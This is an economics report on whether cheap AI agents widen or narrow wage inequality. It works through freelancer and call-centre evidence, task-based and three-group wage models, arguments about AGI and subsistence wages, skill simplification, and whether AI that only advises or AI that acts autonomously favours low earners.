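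In the writing study, earnings fell by a larger percentage than the number of jobs did. If jobs fell by 2% and earnings by 5%, earnings per job fell by about 3%, so lower pay per job accounted for more of the lost earnings than the drop in the number of jobs.

Nearly all of this evidence covers chatbots that clients or freelancers operated themselves. Agents that can deliver a whole project are more recent, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still 2.5% in October 2025. Their effect on freelancers could therefore be much larger than these studies found.

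### Did expensive freelancers lose more?

*From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that experienced and top-rated freelancers in occupations exposed to AI fared no better than the rest, with some signs that they lost more. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports more firmly that higher-skilled freelancers on Upwork lost more. Both appear to describe the same study, by Hui, Reshef and Zhou, so they count as one piece of evidence.

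One possible reason is that AI helps weaker writers more, as it did in the call centres. If a $15-an-hour writer with ChatGPT writes nearly as well as a $60-an-hour writer, clients have less reason to pay the higher rate.

Teutloff and colleagues compared types of work and found a different pattern. Where AI could replace freelancers, demand fell most for short-term jobs, which are probably cheaper on average. In fields where AI makes people more useful, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. The best-supported answer is that established writers lost at least as much as cheap ones, while beginners lost out in technical work. None of these studies ranked freelancers directly by price, and experience and ratings are only a rough substitute.

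### Pay can change faster on a platform

Freelancers negotiate a price for each new job, so clients can pay less once they know the work takes less time. Suppose a writer charges $50 for an article that takes two hours. With AI it takes one hour, so at first the writer earns twice as much per hour. Once clients learn this, they offer $25. The writer is back to $25 an hour and needs twice as many orders to earn the same income, but clients can now also write the article themselves with AI.

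Bangladeshi freelancers described this problem in interviews for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Most of the 30 used AI, and most of those who did expected it to shrink their market. The study found that when clients use the same tools, the price comes to be based on the faster working time. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, but the finding fits the fall in earnings per job on Upwork.

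Call centre employees usually earn the same hourly wage even if queries take half as long, because employers seldom cut the pay of people they keep. Employers can instead reduce staff by not replacing people who leave, so applicants lose out first. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives over the next decade, all to replace departing workers, so a hiring freeze could quickly eliminate many openings.

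Revelio Labs found that in middle-income countries, half of the former call centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher.

Alibaba's support workers do call centre work, but as freelancers who earn a fee for each chat. During the experiment they got the full fee even when the AI agent resolved the chat, so the agent could raise their hourly earnings. Alibaba could take that gain away by lowering the fee, without dismissing anyone.

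## How could replacing low-paid workers widen inequality?

Cheap AI agents could widen inequality by lowering pay in low-paid jobs and raising it for people who are already well paid. Once an agent can resolve a chat, Alibaba has little reason to pay a support worker more than the agent costs. Support workers who earned more than that would look for other jobs, and most of the jobs they could get quickly are low-paid. They would compete with the people already doing those jobs, so pay there would fall too. Meanwhile, pay would rise for people whom employers need more as agents spread, such as the engineers who build them, most of whom were already well paid.

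### A ceiling on pay

An agent is a perfect substitute for a person if the employer cares only about which of them is cheaper. The employer then won't pay a person more than the break-even wage, which is the full cost of having the agent do the same work, including checking and errors.

In the workforce of 100, clerks earned $20 an hour and cleaners $15. If an agent does an hour's clerical work for $9, a clerk can either accept $9 to keep the work or become a cleaner. The clerk loses $11 an hour by staying and $5 by leaving. However cheap the agent is, workers therefore lose little if they can move to a job that pays almost as much, but their pay falls to the agent's price if they have no other job to move to.

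*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) applies the same limit to an economy where AI could do all work, given enough computing power. In that economy, nobody can earn more than the value of the computing power needed to copy their work. If copying an hour of cleaning took $10 worth of computing, a cleaner could earn at most $10 an hour. Pay wouldn't fall to zero, because a person who does the work frees scarce computing power for other uses. People might keep some jobs permanently, but only because so many people do them that the pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

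### Crowding into other jobs

Replacing clerks with AI agents can lower the pay of people whose work no agent can do. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy in which displaced workers crowd into services that people can only buy locally. Each extra worker there adds less output than the one before, so pay falls. A firm deciding whether to adopt AI ignores this cost because it falls on other firms' workers. Lower pay also slows further adoption, since the remaining firms save less by replacing their workers.

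How far pay falls depends on how many more people employers hire when labour gets cheaper. Suppose all 20 clerks become cleaners, which doubles the number of cleaners to 40. If a 1% pay cut leads employers to hire about 5% more cleaners, pay falls from $15 to about $13. If they hire only 2% more, pay falls to $10.61.

If they hire just 1% more, pay would have to fall to $7.50, but it stops falling at $9 because clerks would rather go back to clerical work at the agent's price than clean for less. Cleaners therefore also end up earning the agent's price, even though the agent can't clean.

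The effect on the actual American workforce is likely to be smaller than in this example. If half of the 5.1 million customer service representatives and office clerks moved into the six largest physical and counter occupations, the number of workers there would rise by 12%. With the hiring responses of 5% and 2% used above, pay would fall by 2.3% to 5.6%, or roughly 40 cents to a dollar an hour. If pay at the 10th percentile fell by the same percentage and the median didn't change, the 50/10 ratio would rise from 1.94 to between 1.99 and 2.06. This would be a modest change in the wage distribution, though the loss would matter to people earning $16 an hour.

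### The task model

Replacing workers also makes production cheaper, which can raise pay. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the model that most economists use to weigh these effects. It treats the economy as a collection of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also lowers costs and raises output, so employers need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). The economy also creates new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

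Average pay equals output per hour of work multiplied by the labour share. The table shows each effect for a made-up economy in which agents take over a tenth of people's work.

| What happens | Output per hour | Labour share | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50.00 | 60% | $30.00 |
| Displacement only | $50.00 | 54% | $27.00 |
| Displacement, and output rises 5% | $52.50 | 54% | $28.35 |
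| Displacement, and output rises 15% | $57.50 | 54% | $31.05 |
| Output rises 5%, and new tasks restore the labour share | $52.50 | 60% | $31.50 |

Without new tasks, output has to rise by 11% to keep average pay at $30. A gain that large is less likely if the agent is barely cheaper than the person it replaces. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that workers should therefore hope for AI that is far better than they are at the tasks it takes over. The problem is worse with low-paid work, because replacing each hour of it saves less money and adds less to the economy.

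Wages also depend on investment. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation pushes wages down while growth in machines, buildings and other capital pushes them up. With faster automation, people must invest a larger share of output to keep wages from falling.

New tasks have created many jobs in the past, but displaced clerks might not get the next ones. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. It also cites Lin's finding that new kinds of work concentrate in dense places with many skilled workers. New tasks could therefore restore average pay and still leave a wider gap between professionals and everyone else.

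### What if agents are imperfect substitutes?

Agents still differ from people in most jobs, as the poor ratings from Alibaba's customers suggest. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives how closely AI must resemble labour before more of it lowers pay. In its model, a 1% increase in the amount of AI changes pay by this percentage:

s × [(1 − α) − (σ − 1)/σ]

Here s is AI's share of the work done by people and AI, and α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, about a third. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers switch between workers and AI. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the price of AI relative to labour raises the amount of AI used per worker by 2%. The first term in the square brackets is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect.

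The two terms in the brackets cancel out when σ is about 3. More AI raises pay if σ is 2, because the brackets then contain 0.67 − 0.5, and lowers it if σ is 10, because they contain 0.67 − 0.9. AI can therefore replace people fairly easily and still raise wages. But the formula gives a single wage for the whole economy, and σ is probably much higher for data entry than for most other work, so data entry keyers could lose pay while the average rises.

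### Jackson and Kanik's three kinds of worker

A model of earnings inequality needs more than one wage. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups by what they do. Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as customer service, routine coding and translation. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI, and other employers want them too. The third group, which includes nurses, teachers and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

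The model has an AI industry and an industry that makes everything else. In simplified notation, they produce

AI = A × S₁^s × C₁^(1−s)

Goods = B × (S₂ + AI)^x × C₂^y × F^z, where x + y + z = 1

S, C and F are the amounts of substitutable, complementary and third-group labour, and the numbers 1 and 2 mark the industry. A and B are the two industries' productivity, and the exponents measure how important each input is. The s here is different from the one in the previous formula. The plus sign makes AI a perfect substitute for substitutable labour, because a unit of either adds the same amount.

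As long as firms use both, the two must cost the same, so substitutable workers' pay equals the price of AI. Competition keeps that price at the cost of building AI. If only complementary workers build it (s = 0), a unit of AI costs their wage divided by A. Setting this equal to substitutable workers' pay gives

complementary pay ÷ substitutable pay = A

If AI becomes twice as productive, the ratio doubles. Complementary workers gain because the AI industry has to outbid other employers who also need them. The third group always receives the same share of output, so its pay grows at the same rate as the economy.

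The table applies these formulas to one of the cases that Jackson and Kanik plot, in which the three groups are equally large and equally important. Everyone starts at $20 an hour.

| AI productivity (A) | Total output | Substitutable | Third group | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adoption begins) | 100 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 2 | 104 | $13.87 | $20.80 | $27.73 |
| 4 | 116 | $9.28 | $23.21 | $37.13 |

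When AI's productivity first doubles, output grows by just 4%, but substitutable workers lose 31% of their pay.

In general, the model has two productivity thresholds. Below the first, AI costs more than the workers it would replace, so nobody builds it. Above the second, all substitutable workers have moved to the AI industry, where they help train and check AI, and everyone's pay grows with output again. If the AI industry relies equally on substitutable and complementary workers, the thresholds are 2 and about 3.46, and complementary workers eventually earn three times as much as substitutable ones.

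In the case shown in the table, the AI industry has no use for substitutable workers, so there is no second threshold and their pay keeps falling. The second threshold also disappears if AI can do substitutable workers' jobs in the AI industry. A former programmer might find work checking AI's code, but AI companies are unlikely to hire most displaced office clerks, so the table is probably more realistic for low-paid workers.

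### Who has to lose for the gap to widen?

The substitutable workers in this model needn't be low-paid. They could be programmers on $60 an hour, with cleaners on $15 as the third group. If AI's productivity doubles after adoption begins, the percentages in the table still apply, so the programmers' pay falls to $41.60 and the cleaners' rises to $15.60. The ratio of programmers' pay to cleaners' pay drops from 4.0 to 2.7. If the substitutable workers are instead clerks on $20 and the third group are teachers on $30, the ratio of teachers' pay to clerks' pay rises from 1.5 to 2.25.

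Workers who complement AI gain relative to others in both cases, but so few people build AI that their gains might hardly affect the 90/10 ratio. In the model, inequality therefore widens across the main part of the wage distribution only if the workers AI replaces started near the bottom, and many of the most exposed workers did not.

The cleaners gain here because nobody else can take their jobs. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, displaced workers can move into jobs like cleaning, which lowers pay there. This crowding therefore matters more for the lowest-paid workers than AI's direct effect does.

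Jackson and Kanik also tried a more flexible production function for AI, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But their model leaves out new kinds of work and the costs of retraining or finding a job.

### A single seller of AI

So far, AI companies have competed on price. A monopoly would charge more, which would slow adoption. Workers AI can replace would then lose less pay, and workers it complements would gain less. In a version of Jackson and Kanik's model with only these two groups, where both are equally important and only the complementary workers build AI, a price 21% above cost leaves replaceable workers with 10% higher pay than under competition. The wage gap is narrower, but output is lower, and part of it becomes profit, which wage ratios don't include.

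Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopoly AI seller can harm displaced workers twice. They study a country that imports its AI, so the seller's profits go abroad. Less skilled workers lose pay when cheap AI arrives. If the seller later raises its price, firms that use AI may produce less and need fewer of the less skilled workers they still employ. The second harm requires AI to have already replaced so much skilled labour that those firms depend mainly on less skilled people, and it is not the normal effect of a higher price.

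In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) argue that an AI company that mainly wants a stable labour market should charge more than the profit-maximising price for a while, especially if its AI may displace low-income workers. They argue that a company that cares about both profit and people's overall welfare should charge close to cost, because the gains from wider use outweigh the harm to displaced workers.

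### When pay can't fall

In Jackson and Kanik's model, wages can fall as far as necessary to keep everyone employed. A minimum wage limits how far they can fall. When AI's productivity reaches 2 in the table, substitutable workers keep their jobs but their pay falls by 31%, to $13.87. With a legal minimum of $15, employers would give all the work that AI can do to AI, and these workers would lose their jobs.

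A wage floor also limits how many displaced workers can find other jobs. Suppose again that 20 clerks want to join 20 cleaners, and that employers hire about 2% more cleaners for each 1% cut in pay. Without a floor, all 40 work for $10.61 an hour. With a floor of $13, there is work for fewer than 27 people, and the other 13 or so are unemployed unless employers divide the work into shorter shifts. If all 40 share it, each works about 27 hours a week instead of 40 and earns $346, compared with $424 for a full week without the floor.

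The wage floor narrows the gap in hourly pay but widens the gap in weekly pay. A middle earner on $30 an hour makes 2.3 times as much as the cleaners per hour and 3.5 times as much per week. Without a floor, both ratios would be 2.8. The cleaners' loss of total pay depends on how strongly employers respond to wages. If hiring fell by less than 1% for each 1% rise in pay, the floor would raise the cleaners' combined earnings.

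In Britain, many low-paid workers already earn just above the minimum wage, so their hourly pay can hardly fall. Any harm from crowding would mostly come through fewer jobs or shorter hours, which an hourly 50/10 ratio does not measure.

### Could new demand absorb the clerks?

Cheaper clerical work leaves customers with money to spend on other things. If an agent does an hour's clerical work for $9, replacing the 20 clerks saves $220 an hour. If firms pass all of that saving on to customers, who spend it on cleaning, it pays for 14 more cleaners at $15 an hour. Most of the clerks could then find work as cleaners without pushing down cleaners' pay. If customers spend only a tenth of the saving on cleaning, it pays for one or two more cleaners. If the agent costs $18 an hour, the saving is only $40, which pays for two more cleaners even if customers spend all of it on cleaning.

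Money that isn't spent on automated work goes to other things, many of which need people. AI Frontiers gives the example of corn, which costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs around $4. Machines made the farming cheap, so most of the price of the chips covers transport, packaging and shops, where people still do much of the work. On this view, automation shifts spending towards bottlenecks, meaning necessary work that machines do badly, and pay there rises.

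High pay at a bottleneck also gives firms a reason to automate it. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), if the economy can't easily substitute one task for another, automation keeps spreading and squeezes people into fewer tasks. Wages eventually stop growing because the losses from displacement cancel out the gains from productivity. If tasks are easier to substitute, automation can leave some of them to people, and wages keep rising. Restrepo also concludes that firms will eventually automate every bottleneck once AI can do everything. Care workers and cleaners could therefore benefit from new demand for years while robots are expensive, but the models give no reason to expect this to last forever.

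### Moving up instead of down

The argument also assumes that displaced workers can't move into better-paid jobs. Findings from Manning and Aguirre and from Revelio Labs suggest that this is realistic for many office clerks and call centre workers.

Retraining helps those who complete it, but may do little for the rest. In Jackson and Kanik's model, retraining workers whom AI can replace for jobs that complement it, such as engineering, lets more people earn the higher wage. It doesn't change the ratio between the two groups' pay while adoption is under way, because having more engineers makes AI cheaper to build, which lowers the pay of replaceable workers in the same proportion as the engineers' own.

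*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 imaginary workers based on Chinese data, using a language model to decide whether each would retrain, change occupation, stay put or quit. Over five simulated years, average pay in the top tenth rose from 5.27 to 7.66 times that in the bottom tenth. This is very weak evidence about real wages, because the researchers fixed many of the pay changes in advance, including a 21% rise for successful retraining, and the simulation has no firms or demand for labour. In repeated runs, the ratio reached 7.31 with AI and 6.40 without it, so more than half of the increase occurred without AI.

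### Could wages fall below subsistence?

The most extreme version of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, defines as technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work. Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, starts with a standard production function:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Because AGI can do everything a person can, each new AI system counts as another worker in L.

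Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. Doubling labour alone cuts pay by 24%. If capital doubles too, pay still falls by 7%, because a and b add up to less than 1. The remaining 0.1 represents inputs that investment can't expand, such as land. Ten doublings of both would halve pay, unless technology had doubled output from the same inputs.

Before the Industrial Revolution, scarce farmland kept most people's pay near subsistence. When pay fell below that level, people starved, and the smaller workforce pushed pay back up. AI systems don't need food, so if running one costs less than feeding a person, pay could stay below what people need to survive.

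For wages to fall below subsistence, AI must be able to replace people in every task, essential inputs must stay scarce, and innovation must be too slow to make up for the scarcity. Barnett puts the chance of this at 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. The argument supports the longer forecast better, because Barnett expects innovation to stop raising wages only as technology approaches physical limits, which he thinks are still far off. A crash within 20 years would more likely require AI systems to multiply much faster than factories, roads and other capital.

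Barnett accepts the common reply that people would still have a comparative advantage in some work, meaning the work in which they are least bad relative to AI. But Barnett points out that this work might not pay enough to buy food.

Restrepo's stronger reply is that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. In an efficient economy, workers as a whole must therefore earn at least as much as before, although people with particular skills can earn less. This argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the zone would have to compete with AI companies for it. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and adds that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. But a cleaner who owns none of these resources would receive only the wage, which could fall.

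## How could cheap AI agents narrow inequality?

Cheap AI agents could narrow the gap between high and low earners in three ways. They could take over well-paid work and push down pay near the top. They could shift demand towards physical and personal work that agents can't do, which would raise the pay of workers such as cleaners and care aides. They could also lower the skill a task requires, so that less skilled people can move into better-paid jobs. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls this last effect simplification. In the paper's model, simplification causes nearly all of the narrowing.

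The table applies each possibility to the workforce of 100, with its 20 cleaners, 20 clerks, 40 middle earners and 20 professionals.

| What happens | 10th | 50th | 90th | 90/10 | 90/50 | 50/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $15 | $30 | $60 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Agents push professionals' pay down to $45 | $15 | $30 | $45 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Demand for cleaning pushes cleaners' pay up to $18 | $18 | $30 | $60 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
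| Simplification lets people move up | $16 | $30 | $50 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In the last row, ten middle earners become professionals, ten clerks take the jobs they leave, and five cleaners become clerks. Professional pay falls to $50 because more people can do the work, and cleaners' pay rises to $16 because there are fewer cleaners.

### Lower pay near the top

The workers most exposed to AI agents earn more than average, and replacing an hour of their work saves an employer more than replacing an hour of a clerk's. But their pay could fall a lot without changing the 90/10 ratio, which falls only if agents also lower pay in the top tenth. In the United States, the 90th percentile is about $73 an hour, while people in business and financial operations earn an average of $45.78.

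This kind of compression could even lower pay at the bottom, if former professionals take jobs that clerks would otherwise have had.

### Higher pay for physical work

Money that customers save on office work can raise demand for cleaning and care, but pay in those jobs rises only if demand grows faster than the number of people seeking them. If half of America's office clerks and customer service representatives moved into the largest physical and counter occupations, demand in those occupations would have to grow by 12% to keep pay the same.

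Pay can also rise because workers leave. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, building cleaning and maintenance has the largest rise in average pay of any occupational group, but its employment falls. The likely reason is that cleaners can now get better jobs, since greater demand for cleaning would probably increase employment too. Even this gain therefore depends largely on simplification.

### How the model works

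Althoff and Reichardt treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and a worker as a bundle of five skills: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Each task requires a certain level of each skill, on a scale from 1 to 7. More skill makes a worker somewhat more productive in every task, but a worker who falls short of a requirement loses output. For a shortfall in one skill, the worker's productivity is multiplied by

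exp(−0.044 × shortfall²)

A worker one point short of the requirement produces about 4% less than one who meets it, a worker two points short 16% less, and a worker three points short 33% less. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the worker who was three points short becomes 25% more productive, the worker who was two points short becomes 14% more productive, and a fully qualified worker gains nothing.

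People in the model also learn on the job, by doing tasks a little above their level. Each year they choose an occupation, weighing its pay against what they would learn there. Changing occupation costs them the equivalent of 29% of a year's pay.

To estimate how strongly each skill affects pay, Althoff and Reichardt used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, which has followed a group of Americans since they were young. The survey includes their scores on a military aptitude test and a record of their later jobs and pay. The researchers used data from age 25 up to the 2022 survey.

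No such record exists for what AI will be able to do, so they used language models to rate 19,530 tasks from the US Labor Department's database. Their main results use ratings from Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person five days.

| Channel | Effect in the model | What the language model rated | Moderate scenario |
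|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Everyone produces more in a task, by the same percentage | Working time AI saves | 25%, including time saved through simplification |
| Automation | Machines do the task | Whether AI can do at least 90% of it | 22% of tasks |
| Simplification | The task requires less skill | Skill needed without and with AI | Most often one point lower |

These ratings are the weakest part of the study. Althoff and Reichardt compared language models' ratings of skill requirements with those of two human experts and found a correlation of 0.70, but only for economists' tasks. They also compared predicted time savings with experimental results. The prediction was 30% for every trial involving programming, while the measured gains ranged from 65% down to minus 19%, in a trial where AI slowed experienced developers. The ratings are about right on average but don't capture differences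 between programming jobs.

The evidence for simplification itself is stronger. Since 2022, the expertise that employers ask for in American job advertisements has fallen in the occupations where the ratings predict the most simplification, relative to other occupations. This trend did not exist before 2022.

### How far does inequality fall?

In the moderate scenario, the 90/10 ratio falls by 24% and average wages rise by 28%. The ratio falls by 13% if AI progresses slowly and by 33% if it progresses rapidly. A 24% fall would take the ratio for full-time American workers from 4.6 to about 3.5. But the model's ratio before AI is 3.0, compared with 4.0 in the survey data, partly because the model leaves out regional, racial and gender differences in pay.

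Simplification accounts for nearly all of the narrowing. When Althoff and Reichardt remove it, leaving only augmentation and automation, inequality rises slightly. Automation has little effect on the pay gap because the tasks it removes from an occupation are, on the whole, about as demanding as those that remain. A lawyer whose work is partly automated still needs roughly the same skills for the rest.

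Augmentation alone raises average wages by 22% and automation alone by 8%, but simplification alone lowers them by 3%, because people who do easier tasks learn less. Verbal and technical skills decline most. Simplification therefore narrows the wage gap partly by making skills less valuable.

The estimate of average wages was 24% in Althoff and Reichardt's November 2025 draft and 21% in the January abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *AI, labor markets, and wages* (2026). The conclusion about simplification has stayed the same.

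### What if low-skilled workers adopt AI more slowly?

The main results assume that everyone uses AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to start. Althoff and Reichardt therefore added an adoption cost, which they estimated from surveys of AI use at work in 2024, using education as a stand-in for ability to learn. The cost is 28% of a worker's output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. Firms adopt AI for a worker only if the gain exceeds this cost.

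With these costs, the 90/10 ratio in the moderate scenario falls by 15% instead of 24%, and average wages rise by only 0.3% instead of 28%. The narrowing now looks more like a transfer, because if the gap shrinks while the average hardly changes, some better-paid workers must be earning less.

The 0.3% is probably too low for the long run, because firms in the model keep paying the adoption cost for as long as they use AI. Althoff and Reichardt expect that cost to fall as the technology matures. The difference between workers may also be shrinking. The MIT economist David Autor said in an interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2026) that people across education groups now use AI equally. This suggests that the 2024 surveys overstate the barrier today, though people who use AI equally may not benefit from it equally.

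### Why falling pay can be a good sign

In the model, the occupations that gain the most workers are often those where relative pay falls most. Engineering and science grow fastest, and their average pay drops the most. Someone who looked only at pay by occupation might conclude that AI had harmed the people in these jobs.

Average pay in a profession can fall even as people who join it from lower-paid work gain. In the workforce of 100, professional pay falls from $60 to $50 an hour, so the 20 established professionals lose $10 each. The ten newcomers, who used to earn $30, gain $20 each. Their total gain equals the established professionals' total loss, and it goes to people who earned half as much. Average pay can also fall without anyone losing. If two people on $60 are joined by a less skilled colleague on $45, the average drops to $55.

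Althoff and Reichardt use radiologists as an example. Between 2016 and 2024, as hospitals adopted AI that reads scans, the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 23%, compared with 10% for all workers. Their pay rose by 30%, less than the average of 37%. The model predicts this pattern for an occupation that becomes easier to enter, but American radiologists still need a medical degree and years of specialist training, so easier entry is unlikely to be the reason.

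Licensing is a problem for the whole argument, because the model assumes the same switching cost for every change of occupation. AI may let a paralegal draft what only a lawyer could draft before, but the paralegal's pay won't rise much if the law still requires a lawyer to sign it.

### A similar model with the opposite result

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) also models AI that makes skilled jobs easier to enter, and finds that inequality rises. Its main model covers only differences between occupations. The ratios in the table come from converting its results for log wages.

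| What AI changes | 90/10 ratio across occupations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 |
| Entry barriers only | 2.9 |
| Productivity only | 3.9 |
| Both | 3.5 |

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, easier entry into occupations also narrows the earnings gap, but productivity gains widen it by more. They find that AI saves the most time in occupations that require the most expertise, whereas in Althoff and Reichardt's model productivity gains are spread fairly evenly between high and low earners. The highest earners also face less competition from new entrants in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model. Few people have nearly enough expertise to become, say, aerospace engineers, so reducing the expertise required lets in hardly anyone.

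The models also differ in the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily customers switch between the products of different occupations. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, an occupation's pay is proportional to

A^(1 − 1/σ) × L^(−1/σ)

where A is the productivity of its workers and L is their number. Hosseini and Lichtinger set σ to 5. A 1% productivity gain then raises pay by 0.8%, and 1% more workers lower it by 0.2%. At 1.57, the value Althoff and Reichardt use, the same changes raise pay by 0.36% and lower it by 0.64%. A low σ therefore makes newcomers matter more and productivity matter less, and both differences favour a narrower gap.

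The lower value has better support. It is the midpoint of two published estimates, 1.34 and 1.81, and Hosseini and Lichtinger themselves cite a range of 1.4 to 2 for substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. Those estimates cover broader or different groups of workers, so they don't conclusively show which value is right. But part of the disagreement comes from an assumption that has little to do with AI.

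Even where easier entry narrows inequality, the narrowing takes time. In a second version of their model, Hosseini and Lichtinger include the time it takes to retrain for each occupation, which AI shortens by 23% on average. Lower barriers alone then reduce inequality between occupations by about 9%, and the first 80% of that reduction takes nine years.

### From novices' gains to the whole economy

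Much of the optimism about AI and inequality comes from experiments like the one in call centres, where an AI assistant mainly helped the least skilled workers. *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns against drawing conclusions about the economy from such results. The experiments compare people within one occupation, but much of the gap between high and low earners comes from pay differences between occupations.

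Suppose two clerks earn $18 and $22 an hour and two lawyers earn $50 and $70. AI raises the weaker clerk's output by 20% and doesn't help the better one. It raises the weaker lawyer's output by 40% and the better lawyer's by 10%. If pay follows output, the clerks then earn $21.60 and $22, and the lawyers $70 and $77. The gap has narrowed within both occupations. But the lawyers' average pay has risen from 3.0 to 3.4 times the clerks' average, and a cleaner on $15 an hour has gained nothing.

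GovAI expects something like this in the near term, because AI may help high-income workers most. Later, it expects automation to shift income from workers to owners of capital.

Althoff and Reichardt answer the first point by letting people change jobs in their model, rather than assuming that gains within a job carry over to the economy. A clerk can become a paralegal, and a cleaner can take the clerk's place. This answer works only if employers hire the people trying to change jobs. Althoff and Reichardt concede the second point, since their model covers only wages.

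### Why hire anyone for a simplified task?

Suppose a firm pays a lawyer $60 an hour to check contracts. A former clerk with a good AI assistant can do it for $30. The firm saves money, the clerk gets a raise, and the pay gap between the clerk and the lawyer narrows. But if an agent can check the contracts by itself for $5, including the cost of catching its errors, the firm needs neither the lawyer nor the clerk for this work.

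The most serious objection to the case for simplification is that once AI makes a task easy enough for a beginner, it may be close to doing the task alone. Beginners could then benefit only briefly. In customer service, agents that send replies came a few years after assistants that suggest them.

Althoff and Reichardt allow for tasks that AI takes over completely. In their moderate scenario, for example, AI can automate all 12 tasks of telemarketers, and employment in their occupational group falls sharply. In *Study: Lower-skilled workers earn more in an AI world*, an article from SIEPR, his institute at Stanford, Althoff says that the harm to exposed workers depends on whether AI automates, accelerates or simplifies their tasks. The rapid scenario has more automation than the moderate one, and inequality falls further.

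But even the rapid scenario has machines doing only 37% of tasks, though it includes AI that surpasses all customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and most people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It is hard to see why employers would still need people for the other 63%. If agents instead took over most of the tasks that AI simplifies, the more relevant result would be the one without simplification, in which inequality rises slightly. Even that might be too optimistic, because nobody in the model is ever unemployed.

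Evidence on hiring so far gives some support to the objection. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted generative AI. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, found that after ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14–15% relative to those for senior developers. Employers may be asking for less expertise in job advertisements while still hiring fewer beginners.

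### Advisers and agents

Whether AI works alone or only gives advice can decide who gains from it. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass on the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable colleagues, called solvers. Each person can solve a share z of all problems, and each question takes up a fraction h of a solver's time. One solver can therefore support

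1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

workers. If workers face one problem a day and can solve half of them, and a question takes half a day, a solver can support four workers.

AI in the model can solve a share a of problems, and there is more than enough computing power to go round. An autonomous agent can either do routine work or give advice. Because it could always produce a by working alone, a firm has to pay that much to use it as an adviser. AI that can only give advice has no other use, so competition pushes its price to zero. A worker who relies on AI for help therefore earns

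a × (1 − h × (1 − z)) if the AI is autonomous, and

a if it can only advise.

The table shows pay calculated for the cases that Ide and Talamàs plot, in which h is one half and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Basic AI solves 42.5% of problems and advanced AI solves 85%. Pay of 1 equals what someone who can solve every problem would produce working alone.

| Type of AI | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person | Ratio |
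|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 1.58 | 4.4 |
| Basic, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 | 7.5 |
| Basic, advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 | 3.7 |
| Advanced, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 | 4.7 |
| Advanced, advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 | 1.5 |

Basic autonomous AI cuts the pay of the least knowledgeable people by a quarter. They compete with it for routine work, and the best problem solvers stop helping them because supervising AI pays better. If the same AI can only advise, it raises the pay of the least knowledgeable people.

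Advanced autonomous AI helps the least knowledgeable people by giving them good advice and the most knowledgeable by doing routine work for them. The people who lose out are in between, including anyone who knows exactly as much as the AI. In the main version of the model, autonomous AI lowers pay at the very top only if it can solve every problem, while AI that can only advise lowers it in both cases in the table.

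Althoff and Reichardt compare simplification to AI that can only advise, the kind that narrows the gap most. Ide and Talamàs point out that the experiments with novices also tested advice-only AI, so the results may not apply to agents. Most real systems fall between advice-only and fully autonomous, and they become more autonomous as agents improve. Restricting agents to advice would protect the least knowledgeable workers but reduce total output.

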